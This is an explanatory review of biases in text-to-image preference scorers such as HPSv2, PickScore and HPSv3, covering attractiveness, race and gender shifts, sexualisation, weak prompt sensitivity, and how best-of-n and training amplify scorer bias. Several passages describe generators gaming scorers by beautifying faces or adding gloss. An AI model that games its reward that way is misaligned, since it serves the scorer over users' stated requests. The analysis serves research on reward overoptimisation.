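In the clearest demonstration, Mannering and colleagues used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" to generate 5,000 images with each of three generators, adjusting the starting noise for 20 steps to raise the HPSv2.1 score. They then estimated attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 1, using a separate network they had trained on attractiveness labels for real photographs.

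During the optimisation, average attractiveness with the generator PixArt-α rose from 0.15 to 0.87, while the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. With SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69. Before the optimisation, PixArt-α had followed the prompt well, but the optimisation undid that.

HPSv2.1 receives the prompt, so a face that fits the word "unattractive" should score higher for matching it. Evidently that increase was smaller than the one the scorer gives attractive faces under almost any prompt. In a longer, 50-step run, the researchers also tried "a photo of a face" and "a photo of an attractive face", and the faces became more attractive with all three prompts. Of the 300 faces in that run, 61 changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger.

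The attractiveness network matched the labels on only 81% of held-out photographs, and it may score a face as more attractive because the image is cleaner. These errors could account for part of the increase from 0.15 to 0.87, but probably not most of it.

Training image generators on these scorers had a similar effect. Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 raised predicted attractiveness, as did training a small face generator on PickScore. The small generator's faces also became younger and more feminine, and many that had not looked White before training looked White afterwards.

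### Correcting the score

Mannering and colleagues propose adjusting a finished score instead of retraining the scorer:

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

S is the original score, A is the predicted attractiveness of the face, and Ŝ is the corrected score. They choose the two constants, β₀ and β₁, to minimise

‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ I(A; Ŝ)

The first term keeps the corrected scores close to the original ones. The second contains the mutual information between attractiveness and the corrected score, which is zero if knowing one gives no information about the other. λ sets the weight of this second term.

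The researchers fitted the constants on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested them on another 9,000 from each. Across four scorers, the correlation between score and attractiveness ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after. For HPSv3 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, it fell from 0.33 to 0.09.

The correction changes the scores very little, because attractiveness explains at most about 12% of their variation. Even if the correction completely removed a correlation of 0.33, the corrected scores would still correlate with the original ones at √(1 − 0.33²), or about 0.94.

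Mannering and colleagues want scores to depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it, but their formula doesn't include the prompt, so someone would have to decide when to apply it. They also didn't test whether corrected scores agree better with people's judgements of quality, or whether a generator optimised for the corrected score would stop beautifying faces. Because the correction subtracts points for predicted attractiveness, the generator could raise its score by making faces that the attractiveness network rates lower but that are just as pretty.

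### Changes of race and gender

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of noise optimisation to study race and gender. Its prompts named an occupation but no race or gender, as in "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". Generators tend to draw the same sort of person for such prompts, so the researchers first searched for starting noise that produced, for example, a Black female doctor. Using three generators, they then optimised that noise for one scorer at a time and classified the person before and after.

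Optimising images for HPS turned, on average, 89.2% of those showing a non-White person into images of a White person. The figure was 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for plain CLIP. People who already looked White nearly always stayed White.

To test the direction of the bias, the researchers also ran the optimisation to lower the score instead of raising it. Non-White people then mostly kept their apparent race, so the scorers' preferences must explain at least part of the shift. If the only cause were unusual starting noise, with any disturbance returning the generator to its default person, lowering the score would have produced the same shift. The gap between HPS and CLIP is less informative. The researchers gave HPS 500 times the weight of CLIP, presumably because the two use different scales, and part of the gap may come from stronger optimisation for HPS.

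The percentages also depend on the classifier. Abdel Magid and colleagues started with the Chicago Face Database, a set of portraits whose subjects had stated their own race and gender. They averaged the CLIP embeddings of the portraits in each of eight groups (four races, two genders) and assigned every generated image to the group with the closest average. This avoids training a network to label people, but it has several weaknesses:

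- It must choose one of the eight groups, however ambiguous the person looks.
- It compares a whole scene, such as a doctor in a hospital, with averages of plain portraits.
- CLIP embeddings also reflect lighting and background, so a brighter image could change group even if the face stayed the same.

The paper does not report how often the classifier agrees with people on generated images, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. The paper's example images show faces changing, and classification errors alone are unlikely to produce a shift as large and one-sided as 89.2%.

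In a second experiment, Abdel Magid and colleagues scored existing sets of images that show the same kind of scene with people of different races and genders. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest on average and Asian people lowest, even when the prompt described a "dishonest" person. For prompts that named an occupation, the gap between women's and men's scores tended to follow women's share of that occupation in the United States.

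Ideally, the images in a set would differ only in race or gender, but the researchers acknowledge that they often differ in other ways, such as earrings, facial hair or small background details. Averaging over many sets doesn't remove these differences if the generator regularly gives one group better lighting or a tidier background. This is a concern because Xu found an effect of skin lightness on generated faces that did not carry over to real ones.

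*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports a conflicting result on race. The study used FLUX to generate people from seven ethnic groups doing everyday things such as baking, then scored the images with prompts that left ethnicity out. It converted the scores into shares of preference, where an even split would give each group 14.3%. HPSv2.0, the original release of HPSv2, gave White people 10.1%, the lowest share of any group. HPSv2.1 gave them 12.4% and gave Black people the lowest share, 11.1%.

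Cai and colleagues also trained a video generator on each scorer. They conclude that training on HPSv2.1 reduced the over-representation of White people. Their measure compares each group's share with the share it would have if all groups were equally common, and the published figures only add up if the groups counted are just those that appeared in the videos. Calculated this way, White people made up 89% of the people in the videos before training, 87% after training on HPSv2.0 and 93% after training on HPSv2.1. Because there were so few non-White people to begin with, the test could show only a small shift towards White people.

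The two studies used different generators, and Abdel Magid and colleagues don't say which release of HPSv2 they tested. Neither study scored real photographs. Optimising the three tested generators for HPS made the people in their images look White, but it isn't clear that HPS generally gives higher scores to pictures of White people.

### Sexualised images of women

PickScore's most worrying effect was to make images more sexual, especially images of women. Abdel Magid and colleagues optimised images for prompts such as "full body photo of a female eating a pizza" and ran a classifier for sexual content before and after. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of flagged images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, the largest overall increase of any scorer. The classifier might flag women's bodies more readily than men's, so the researchers also measured how much of the visible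 person was bare skin. By this measure, the increase was 2.3 times as large for women as for men.

PickScore's training data are a likely source of its bias. When Kirstain and colleagues released the dataset, Pick-a-Pic, they warned that some prompts and images might be sexual despite their filters. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) examined the images users had preferred in ten random samples of 1,000 examples each, and found some with nudity that the prompt hadn't requested, including one for "Japanese redhead woman". The audit also found child sexual abuse material, and the developers took the dataset offline after learning of the findings.

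The audit didn't examine the rejected images, so it doesn't prove that users chose images because they were sexual. If both images in a pair were equally revealing, PickScore would learn nothing about nudity from that choice. More direct evidence comes from *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), which reports that a generator trained on PickScore made more sexual images than one trained on HPSv2, even for nonsexual prompts.

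### Women in the captions of high-scoring images

Filtering with the LAION predictor also affects who appears in training data. Taylor and colleagues searched the captions of the 1.2 billion web images that score at least 4.5 for words describing groups of people. For each word they calculated the pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [P(word and score ≥ 6.5) / (P(word) × P(score ≥ 6.5))]

A positive value means the word appears in captions above the 6.5 cut-off more often than chance would predict. "Woman" and "women" together had the highest value, appearing in 15,706 of the roughly 625,000 captions above the cut-off. Words for men and for LGBTQ+ people were under-represented. "Gay" or "gays" appeared in 102 of these captions, and "non-binary" in none.

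The results for race are harder to interpret. Terms for Asian and African people did better than those for European people, but as Taylor and colleagues point out, captions often don't mention that someone is White. Their search for "white" would also have matched white dresses and white walls.

The predictor does not take captions as input, so something in the pictures must cause these differences. Photographs with "woman" in the caption may more often be carefully lit portraits. The face edits by Mannering and colleagues suggest that facial features and accessories also contribute. The LAION predictor's scores rose when the edits added earrings or arched eyebrows and fell when they added a moustache, though these correlations were only between 0.31 and 0.34. Whatever the cause, removing images below the cut-off leaves a generator's training set with a larger share of pictures captioned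 as showing women and a smaller share captioned as showing men.

### Points for changes nobody requested

These biases make a scorer easier to game because they raise the score for changes that the prompt didn't ask for. Suppose a user asks for a nurse bandaging a patient's hand. A generator could improve the picture by drawing the hand and bandage correctly, but this is difficult and may add little to the score. It could also raise the score by making the nurse younger and prettier. This change works for almost any prompt that puts a face in the picture, so training on many different prompts will keep reinforcing it.

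Even a slight bias in a scorer can change who appears in a large share of the videos from a generator trained on it. In tests by Cai and colleagues, HPSv2.1 scored women only about 0.1 standard deviations higher than men on average. When the prompt gave a person's ethnicity but not their gender, the video generator showed men about 90% of the time before training and 61% after training on HPSv2.1. HPSv2.0 scored men 0.6 standard deviations higher than women, and training on it raised men's share to 96%. Training on HPSv2.1 gave a more balanced result because its bias happened to run against the generator's existing one.

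A preference scorer is supposed to predict what people prefer, so rewarding attractive faces is defensible when the prompt leaves the person's looks open. It is not defensible when the user asks for an unattractive face and gets an attractive one.

The bias is also hard to catch with the usual check for gaming, which is to ask people whether the pictures have improved. If raters favour attractive faces too, they may agree that the higher-scoring pictures are better. Asking them to judge fidelity instead of preference would help only partly.

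## How little the prompt changes the score

An optimiser can make a face attractive even when the prompt specifies an unattractive one, because the scorer receives the prompt but gives it little weight. An aesthetic predictor doesn't use the prompt, so best-of-n selection will choose a beautiful picture of a cat over a plain picture of a tractor even if the user asked for a tractor. This can also distort rankings of image generators. Wu and colleagues singled out CogView2, an older generator, as making attractive pictures but being harder to control, and an aesthetic predictor alone would overrate it.

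### A shared part and a prompt part

The split of PickScore's and HPSv2's scores into a part that ignores the prompt and a part that depends on it works for any preference scorer, including ImageReward and HPSv3, if we write the score as

s(p, x) = a(x) + b(p) + c(p, x)

Here a(x) is the average score that image x would get over many different prompts. For PickScore and HPSv2, this is the term that comes from the average text embedding. b(p) is the amount by which scores for prompt p run above or below normal for all images. c(p, x) is what remains, the bonus or penalty that this image gets under this prompt in particular. When two images compete for one prompt, b(p) cancels:

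s(p, x₁) − s(p, x₂) = [a(x₁) − a(x₂)] + [c(p, x₁) − c(p, x₂)]

Suppose the prompt asks for a tractor. A glossy cat has a = 24 and c = −1.5, and a plain tractor has a = 20 and c = 1.5. The tractor scores 3 points more than the cat for matching the prompt, but the cat scores 4 points more for its looks, so the cat wins by 1. These numbers are only an illustration. No scorer calculates the parts separately, and the size of each part depends on which prompts and images go into the averages.

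*Naïve PAINE* (2026) describes generating 20 images per prompt with several generators and finding that the average preference score varied greatly between prompts, more than between generators. It uses this variation to predict which prompts and starting noise will score well. Some of the variation exists because some prompts are easier to draw well, and the rest is b(p). But b(p) raises or lowers the scores of all images for a prompt together, so it can't help the right image win.

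### What training pairs teach

Both images in a training pair come from the same prompt, so they often show much the same thing. Suppose that in 80 of 100 comparisons, both images contain what the user asked for and the user picks the better-looking one. In the other 20, one image misses the request and the user picks the other, whatever it looks like. A scorer that judged only looks would get all 80 right and about half of the 20, for 90% accuracy, while one that judged only content would get the 20 right and about half of the 80, for 60%. Learning a(x) therefore improves accuracy much more than learning c(p, x), and the imbalance grows as generators get better at following prompts.

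CLIP's original training emphasized the match between image and text, because it compared each image with thousands of captions that belonged to other images. The pairwise loss includes no mismatched captions, so it compares a cat with a tractor only if a generator drew a cat when someone asked for a tractor.

Training on more votes doesn't change this. Ban and colleagues trained their scorer on about five million Arena votes, but they describe it as a measure of overall preference that doesn't explicitly monitor whether an image follows the prompt, and they add separate rewards for that.

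The prompts in HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2, also rarely describe how a picture should look. Users of image generators often add style words. In DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts, 28.5% contain "artstation" and about 15% name the illustrator Greg Rutkowski. Wu and colleagues considered such prompts unfair to generators that hadn't learned these words, and confusing for annotators when the words contradicted each other. They had ChatGPT remove wording unrelated to the main content, including anything about light, sharpness or image quality. One prompt for a picture of the goddess Isis included "renaissance oil painting" and "hyper-realist". The cleaned version mentioned only a regal depiction of Isis.

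This was a reasonable way to make the comparisons cleaner, but it removed the examples that could have taught the scorer that a dark or blurry picture is right when the prompt asks for one. Ma and colleagues kept 103,700 of the cleaned prompts for HPSv3's dataset. They also added prompts written by Midjourney users, but don't describe cleaning those in the same way.

Plain CLIP picks the preferred image in 65.1% of pairs on the HPDv2 test set, and HPSv2, a fine-tuned version of CLIP, does so in 83.3%. When Wu and colleagues froze the text encoder and trained only the image encoder, accuracy was still 82.9%. So fine-tuning could produce nearly all of the gain without changing how the scorer represents prompts.

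The reverse experiment froze the image encoder and reached 78.4%, so all of its gain over plain CLIP had to come from changes to the text embeddings. Fine-tuning could have done this most simply by moving them all in the same direction, towards good-looking pictures, which would enlarge the part of the score that every prompt shares. The result fits that explanation and is close to the 76.8% that an aesthetic predictor gets on this test set. But fine-tuning could also have changed individual prompts' embeddings in useful ways, and we can't tell the two apart from accuracy alone.

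### How far the image alone gets

Some scorers see only the image, while plain CLIP measures only how well the image matches the prompt. Comparing them shows how well each kind of information predicts people's choices. Wu and colleagues tested both on two datasets. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* reports the figures for Pick-a-Pic, and also tests its own image-only scorer, HP, on that dataset.

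| Test set | Plain CLIP | Image only | Preference scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 | 65.1% | 76.8% (LAION predictor) | 83.3% (HPSv2) |
| ImageRewardDB | 57.1% | 57.4% (LAION predictor) | 65.1% (ImageReward) |
| Pick-a-Pic | 64.3% | 50.9% (LAION predictor), 65.0% (HP) | 74.8% (PickScore) |

On HPDv2, ignoring the prompt works much better than measuring only how well the picture matches it, partly because the test set includes pictures from weak generators, which look worse whatever the prompt. On Pick-a-Pic, the LAION predictor gets 50.9%, hardly better than a coin flip, while HP, which also ignores the prompt but was trained on Pick-a-Pic choices, reaches 65.0%. Looks therefore did matter to the Pick-a-Pic users, and the LAION predictor does badly because it scores looks by a different standard from theirs.

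PickScore beats HP by about 10 points. The prompt probably contributes less than that, because much of the HP model's training used a different kind of pair. An image-only scorer trained purely on Pick-a-Pic choices might do better than 65%.

### Word order and relations

CLIP-based scorers use the prompt crudely even when it does affect the score. CLIP's text encoder tends to treat a caption as a bag of words, so "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" get similar embeddings. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, tested several scorers on Winoground, a set of puzzles that each have two images and two captions with the same words in a different order. A scorer can fail by choosing the wrong caption for an image or the wrong image for a caption.

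| Scorer | Right caption for both images | Right image for both captions | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| VQAScore | 60.0% | 57.5% | 46.0% |
| ImageReward | 42.8% | 15.3% | 12.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.8% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| PickScore | 23.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| HPSv2 | 11.5% | 7.8% | 4.0% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |

VQAScore, the researchers' own method, is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the caption describes.

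The middle column matters most for choosing between images, and all three preference scorers do worse there than random choices, which would be right for both captions 25% of the time. Poor understanding of the captions isn't enough to explain this. But a scorer that always picks the same image for both captions would score 0%, because it would be right once and wrong once in every puzzle. If HPSv2 was wrong about both captions no more often than it was right about both, its 7.8% means that it picked the same image for both in at least 84% of puzzles. The same reasoning gives at least 75% for PickScore, compared with 50% for random choices.

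Swapping the words around therefore seldom changed which image won. Plain CLIP has the same problem, so preference training may not be the cause. When two captions have nearly the same embedding, even a small difference in a(x) decides both comparisons. ImageReward's cross-attention should help it relate words to parts of the picture. It chooses captions better than the CLIP-based scorers, but it is still below chance at choosing images. The three preference scorers did better on EqBen, a similar test, than on Winoground, choosing the right image for both captions in 26% to 39% of cases.

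They also do better when prompts differ in more than word order. Lin and colleagues compared scores with human judgements of how well images fit their prompts on five datasets. PickScore and HPSv2 each beat the smaller plain CLIP model on three datasets and lost on two. VQAScore beat all three. Training on people's preferences evidently doesn't erase a scorer's ability to match images with text, but it doesn't much improve how the scorer handles relations either. According to *GenAI-Bench* (2024), the preference datasets may contain too few prompts that combine several objects and relations.

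HPSv2's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the rest of a long prompt can't affect the score. The prompts in *Arena-T2I Hard*, which Ban and colleagues selected from real users' more demanding requests, average about 430 words, so HPSv2 could process less than a fifth of a typical one. HPSv3's vision-language model doesn't have this limit, but a scorer that can process the whole prompt is still trained on votes by people who may not have checked every detail.

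It is uncertain how much those votes depend on the prompt's details. Ban and colleagues broke each prompt into about 30 yes-or-no questions and compared 11 commercial generators' results with their public Arena ranks. Recraft V4 was 29th in the Arena but fourth of the 11 for following prompts, with 79% of the questions answered yes. Hunyuan Image 3.0 was 15th in the Arena but tenth for following prompts, with 61%. They call the Arena rank a weak proxy for following the prompt. Across all 11 generators, though, the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.65, so the votes carry some information about how well a generator follows prompts.

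A more direct test would score each image with another image's prompt, or with no prompt, and count how often the same image still wins. Such published results are hard to find for PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 or HPSv3. Guo and colleagues shuffled captions only for plain BLIP. Its match score fell from 0.996 to 0.086, so BLIP at least responds strongly to the text.

Scorers for written answers offer a closer parallel. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that deleting the question generally changed the scores less than cutting parts of the solution did. The comparison is imperfect, because an answer usually contains a lot of information about its question, while a picture of a cat contains none about a request for a tractor.

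### Prompts that ask for an unusual look

The two parts of the score conflict most when a user wants a picture that most people would call ugly. Guo and colleagues tested this with 300 captions from COCO, a collection of photographs with written descriptions. They took descriptions of bad pictures from the guidelines for VisionReward, another preference scorer, covering 12 properties such as lighting, colour and detail. A language model then rewrote each caption as a prompt for a picture with two to four of these faults, such as poor lighting, missing background detail or objects that look broken.

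Generators made one image from the original caption and one from the altered prompt. The scorers then rated both images against the altered prompt, so the unconventional image made from that prompt should usually have scored higher. A language model decided which image fitted the altered prompt better, and the researchers left out ties.

| Scorer | Agreed with the correct answer | AUROC | Preference data |
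|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 97% | 0.89 | None |
| CLIP | 91% | 0.81 | None |
| PickScore | 85% | 0.71 | Web-app users |
| HPS (the original version) | 84% | 0.65 | Discord users |
| ImageReward | 76% | 0.71 | Hired annotators |
| MPS | 71% | 0.58 | Annotators |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% | 0.53 | Mainly hired annotators |
| HPSv3 | 38% | 0.39 | Annotators and users |

AUROC measures how well the scores separate right images from wrong ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It is a useful check on the percentages because, judging from the paper's other statistics, the unconventional image was the correct answer in about 90% of pairs or more. A scorer that always favored unconventional images would therefore have had a high percentage of correct answers. Even so, the scorers rank in nearly the same order on both measures, and HPSv3 does worse than guessing on both.

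HPSv3's mistakes can be large. In one example, the prompt asked for a noisy, badly lit picture with little background detail, and HPSv3 gave the matching image 0.17 and the conventional one 11.56. These scores can be compared because they are for the same prompt.

The language model's answers aren't perfect either. GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model given the same task, agreed with those answers only 85% of the time, about as often as PickScore did. Small differences near the top of the table may therefore reflect the judge's errors more than the quality of the scorers. But occasional misjudged pairs can't explain why HPSv3 got most pairs wrong.

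### Is preference training to blame?

Guo and colleagues argue that the scorers understand these prompts but that preference training makes them choose the wrong image anyway. Their main evidence is that CLIP and BLIP, which many of the scorers are built on, do well without that training. HPSv3's 38% accuracy also supports the argument. A scorer that couldn't understand the prompts would choose correctly about half the time, so accuracy that low requires a bias toward the wrong image.

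PickScore was also trained on preferences, but it does only about 6 points worse than plain CLIP. HPSv2.1, which started from the same kind of CLIP model, does 34 points worse. So preference training in general doesn't seem to cause the failure. The difference more likely comes from whose choices each scorer learned and what those people were asked to do.

The table offers a possible explanation. The two best preference scorers, PickScore and the original HPS, learned only from the choices of people using image generators. PickScore's users wrote their own prompts, often with style words, and someone who asks for a grainy photograph is likely to pick the grainier one. HPSv2's annotators worked with cleaned prompts and were told to put looks first. Xu and colleagues had ImageReward's annotators rate the fit to the prompt separately before ranking the images, and ImageReward falls in between.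 This is only a pattern across six scorers that also differ in size, age and training method. HPSv3 learned partly from users' choices but came last, though the filter for agreement may have strengthened its bias toward conventional pictures.

HPSv3 is built on Qwen2-VL, so the right control is Qwen2-VL before preference training, not CLIP or BLIP. Running it on the same pairs would show whether it could already tell them apart. It probably could, but the published table doesn't include this test.

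CLIP's 91% is also consistent with its failure on Winoground, because matching the words "dark" and "blurry" to a picture requires no grasp of word order. The argument that the scorers understand the prompt is therefore convincing for requests about style, but not for requests about which object is on top of another.

### Sad faces and real pictures

In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues used Nano Banana, a Google image generator, to make pictures that expressed happiness, then used it to change only the emotion to anger, fear or sadness. When the prompt described the negative emotion, the edited picture should have scored higher than the original. The table shows how often it did.

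| Scorer | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

HPSv3 usually gave the happy picture the higher score even though the prompt asked for the opposite. The happy picture was always the original and the others were always edits, so a scorer that penalized traces of editing would produce the same pattern, and some scorers do give edited faces lower scores. Making the sad picture first and editing it to look happy would settle whether editing caused the result. But HPSv2's better results suggest that the edits weren't badly flawed, and a general penalty for editing wouldn't explain why the results were so much worse for anger than for sadness.

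The researchers also used real pictures, including 2,928 of AVA's contest photographs. In another test, they scored about 10,000 artworks, using a factual description of each one as the prompt. The artworks scored well below generated images, and some scorers rated them below the output of early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4. This is weaker evidence than the tests with matched prompts, because the artworks and generated images had different prompts, and a bland description of an abstract painting may leave out most of what makes it good.

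### Pleasing the majority

A developer could reply that favouring what most people like is a sensible default. Someone who types "a street in Lisbon" probably wants a sharp, well-lit picture, and a blurry result is more often a mistake than an artistic choice. Requests for ugly pictures are also rare. If one prompt in 100 asks for one, a scorer that gets every such prompt wrong loses only 1 percentage point of accuracy.

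Guo and colleagues accept much of this. They don't regard the scorers' behaviour as a technical failure, because the scorers do what their developers trained them to do. They agree that a system may reasonably follow general taste when the user hasn't said otherwise, but they object when it does so against the user's stated wishes. They think a generator should be a tool for carrying out its user's intentions, and that one that quietly cleans up a picture about the horror of war replaces the user's judgement with the majority's. They also worry that people will gradually adapt their requests to what the system makes well.

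The default is easy to defend for the Lisbon street, where the prompt leaves the look open, but it doesn't justify HPSv3's choices in the experiments, because those prompts specified the look. A developer also doesn't have to give up conventional beauty to follow such prompts. Nano Banana's images for the original captions averaged 12.1 on HPSv3, well within the range of attractive generated pictures, and it also produced the requested unconventional look for 99% of the altered prompts, according to the language model that judged them.

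### When an image contains more than the prompt

The prompt part of the score can also work against good pictures. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* argues that scorers based on text matching mark down images that are richer than their prompts. A short prompt such as "a cat on a roof" says nothing about the clouds, the tiles or the evening light, so these details make the image's embedding less like the text's. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* expresses this with an approximation:

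similarity ≈ I(v; t) / √(I(t) × (I(v; t) + I(v|t)))

I(t) is the amount of information in the text, I(v; t) is the information that image and text share, and I(v|t) is what the image adds. If the text contains 10 units and the image covers all of them and adds nothing, the similarity is 10/√(10 × 10) = 1. If the image adds another 30 units, the similarity falls to 10/√(10 × 40) = 0.5, although the image still shows everything the user asked for. CLIP doesn't measure information this way, so the formula indicates only whether the similarity rises or falls, not by how much.

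To test the idea, the researchers had a language model add details of style and content to 800 short prompts. Six generators made images from both versions of each prompt. The table shows how much the average score changed when the images came from the detailed prompts. CLIP's similarity is multiplied by 100 to match PickScore's scale.

| Generator | CLIP | PickScore | ImageReward | LAION predictor |
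|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −2.7 | −0.29 | −0.27 | +0.29 |
| SDXL | −2.9 | −0.06 | −0.03 | +0.41 |
| SD 3.5 Turbo | −1.4 | −0.02 | −0.04 | +0.23 |
| SD 3.5 Large Turbo | −2.2 | −0.10 | −0.08 | +0.30 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | −1.4 | −0.08 | −0.08 | +0.25 |
| FLUX.1-dev | −0.7 | −0.12 | −0.02 | +0.20 |

PickScore drops for all six generators, but only slightly. The largest drop, 0.29 points, corresponds to a 57% chance that the plainer image is preferred, and the smallest to a chance barely above 50%. These drops are about 6 to 60 times smaller than CLIP's, so learning from people's choices seems to have removed most of the penalty. Some of the remaining penalty may be deserved, since enriched prompts occasionally lead a generator away from the original request. When experts checked 1,000 examples from a larger set made in a similar way, 5% of the images didn't meet the requirements.

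The researchers used that larger set, 360,000 images called Pick-High, to train scorers without this flaw. They combined each new image with a preferred and a rejected image from Pick-a-Pic. No person had compared the new image with the other two, but the researchers always ranked it first because a newer generator had made it from a more detailed prompt.

This matters for the paper's main result, an improvement of nearly 10 points over PickScore in average accuracy. The new scorers identified the constructed winner 100% of the time, which they could do by learning to recognise pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5. On the pairs that people had judged, the best of them reached 66.4%, well below PickScore's 74.8%. PickScore also scored the Pick-High image higher than the preferred Pick-a-Pic image in 75.4% of cases, so extra detail usually doesn't stop it from giving the higher score to a picture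 that is better in other ways.

The new method uses two scores. The ICT (image-contained-text) score measures whether the image includes the content requested in the prompt. Its training targets stop rising once CLIP's similarity reaches a threshold, so that extra detail isn't penalized. The HP score measures how good the image looks, without reference to the prompt. The method multiplies the two, so a picture with none of the requested content should score close to zero, however good it looks. But once a picture has passed the threshold, only its looks can raise the target further, and the prompt no longer keeps a generator from adding gloss.

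Ten annotators did prefer a generator trained with the combined score as its reward to one trained with PickScore, choosing its images 71% of the time across 300 prompts. They judged both how well the images expressed the prompt and how appealing they looked, so the study doesn't show which of the two improved. Extra detail would also be wrong for some prompts, such as the paper's test prompt for a "single green triangle".

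## What happens when images are selected or trained for a high score

A scorer's bias toward vivid colour or pretty faces may change an ordinary picture's score by only a fraction of a point. This bias matters more when someone keeps only the highest-scoring pictures, because a picture can score highly by being better or by having more of whatever the scorer overrates.

### How selection enlarges a small bias

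Suppose each picture's score is the sum of its quality and a bias:

S = Q + B

Suppose an image's score is Q + B, where Q is how good people would find the picture and B is what the scorer adds or subtracts for other reasons. Suppose also that, among pictures for one prompt, Q and B are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

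The highest of four draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-4 raises the score by 1.03 × 1.41, or about 1.46. The gain divides between Q and B in proportion to their variances:

share of the gain that is bias = var(B) / (var(Q) + var(B))

Here, half of the gain in score comes from quality and half from bias, so the chosen picture is 0.73 better in quality and has 0.73 more bias. This split doesn't depend on the number of images, so choosing from 64 instead of 4 increases both gains equally.

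A scorer that is useful for a weak generator can become a poor guide as the generator improves. Suppose the generator improves until nearly all its pictures are good, and the variance of Q falls to 0.25. The scorer hasn't changed, but bias now makes up 1/1.25, or 80%, of the gain. Best-of-4 raises the score by 1.15, of which 0.92 is bias and 0.23 is quality. In a test, the scorer would pick the better of two pictures 65% of the time, down from 75% before the generator improved.

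Real scores follow this arithmetic quite closely. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos, 2025) used the LAION predictor to choose among images from the generator Infinity-2B. The average score was 6.06 without selection, 6.92 for the best of 54 images, 7.08 for the best of 195 and 7.19 for the best of 390. Normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 0.38 would give almost the same gains. We can't tell how much of each gain was quality, because nobody can observe Q and B separately.

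### Where the arithmetic stops holding

In this model, selection always improves quality, though by less than the score suggests, so the model can't describe pictures that get worse as their scores rise. That happens only if the changes that raise the score eventually reduce quality. Suppose a generator adds v units of saturation, which raises the score by v but changes quality by v − v²/2. At v = 1, quality is up by 0.5. At v = 2, it is back to its starting level, and at v = 3, it is down by 1.5, although the score has risen by 3. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on PickScore, quality followed a curve of this shape.

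Quality and bias may also be related before any selection takes place. If the LAION predictor's score were unrelated to how well an image fits its prompt, choosing by it would leave that fit unchanged on average. In the experiment by Riise and colleagues, however, the best-of-390 images matched their prompts less well than unselected ones, with the average CLIP score falling from 0.71 to 0.67 and the average ImageReward score from 0.94 to 0.87. Choosing by ImageReward instead did not weaken the match. On a separate benchmark, it raised the accuracy of requested colours from 0.75 to 0.84, while choosing by the LAION predictor lowered it to 0.74.

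The normal distribution is least reliable at the extremes. A picture's quality is limited, but a scorer's error can be very large for an unusual picture. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points out that scorers trained on people's preferences are accurate only for pictures like those they learned from. Picking the best of four pictures rarely leaves that range, but training a generator for a high score can move all of its pictures out of it.

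### Four ways to push for a higher score

| Method | What changes | What it needs from the scorer | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Which image someone keeps | Scores | The number of images |
| Noise optimisation | The starting noise of one image | The gradient | What the generator can make |
| Reinforcement learning | The generator | Scores | Length of training and any penalty for change |
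| Direct gradients | The generator | The gradient | Length of training and any penalty for change |

The table orders the methods roughly from the weakest optimization pressure to the strongest, though a long run of one method can apply more pressure than a short run of the next.

Best-of-n selection is the mildest method. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) describes it as a random search over starting noises. Because the chosen image must be one of the n candidates, selection can make any kind of image at most n times as common as it was. The gain also grows slowly with n. If scores are normally distributed, doubling the gain from best-of-4 takes about 31 images, and tripling it takes about 600. Smarter searches reach higher scores with the same number of images. Riise and colleagues also tried beam search, which scores images during generation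 and continues only from the most promising partial ones. With 390 images, it reached an aesthetic score of 7.75, compared with 7.19 for best-of-390.

Noise optimisation follows the gradient, so it doesn't have to wait for a lucky draw. *ReNO* uses generators that make an image in a single step, which lets it trace the score back to the noise cheaply. It takes 50 steps and 20 to 50 seconds per image. To keep the noise realistic, it adds a term that is highest when the noise has its usual length:

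K(ε) = (d − 1) log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2

ε is the noise, d is how many numbers it contains and ‖ε‖ is its length. The term doesn't restrict the noise's direction, so unusual patterns are still possible. The method works well in moderation. When it optimised for four scorers together, people preferred its images to those of the unaided generator, SD-Turbo, in up to 77% of comparisons. But similar optimisation can change a person's apparent race.

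Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. The generator makes several images for a prompt, and training makes the steps that led to the high-scoring ones more likely. The method needs only the scores, so it works even when the scorer's gradient is unavailable. Black, Janner and colleagues introduced an early version for image generators, DDPO, in 2023 and used the LAION predictor as one of its rewards.

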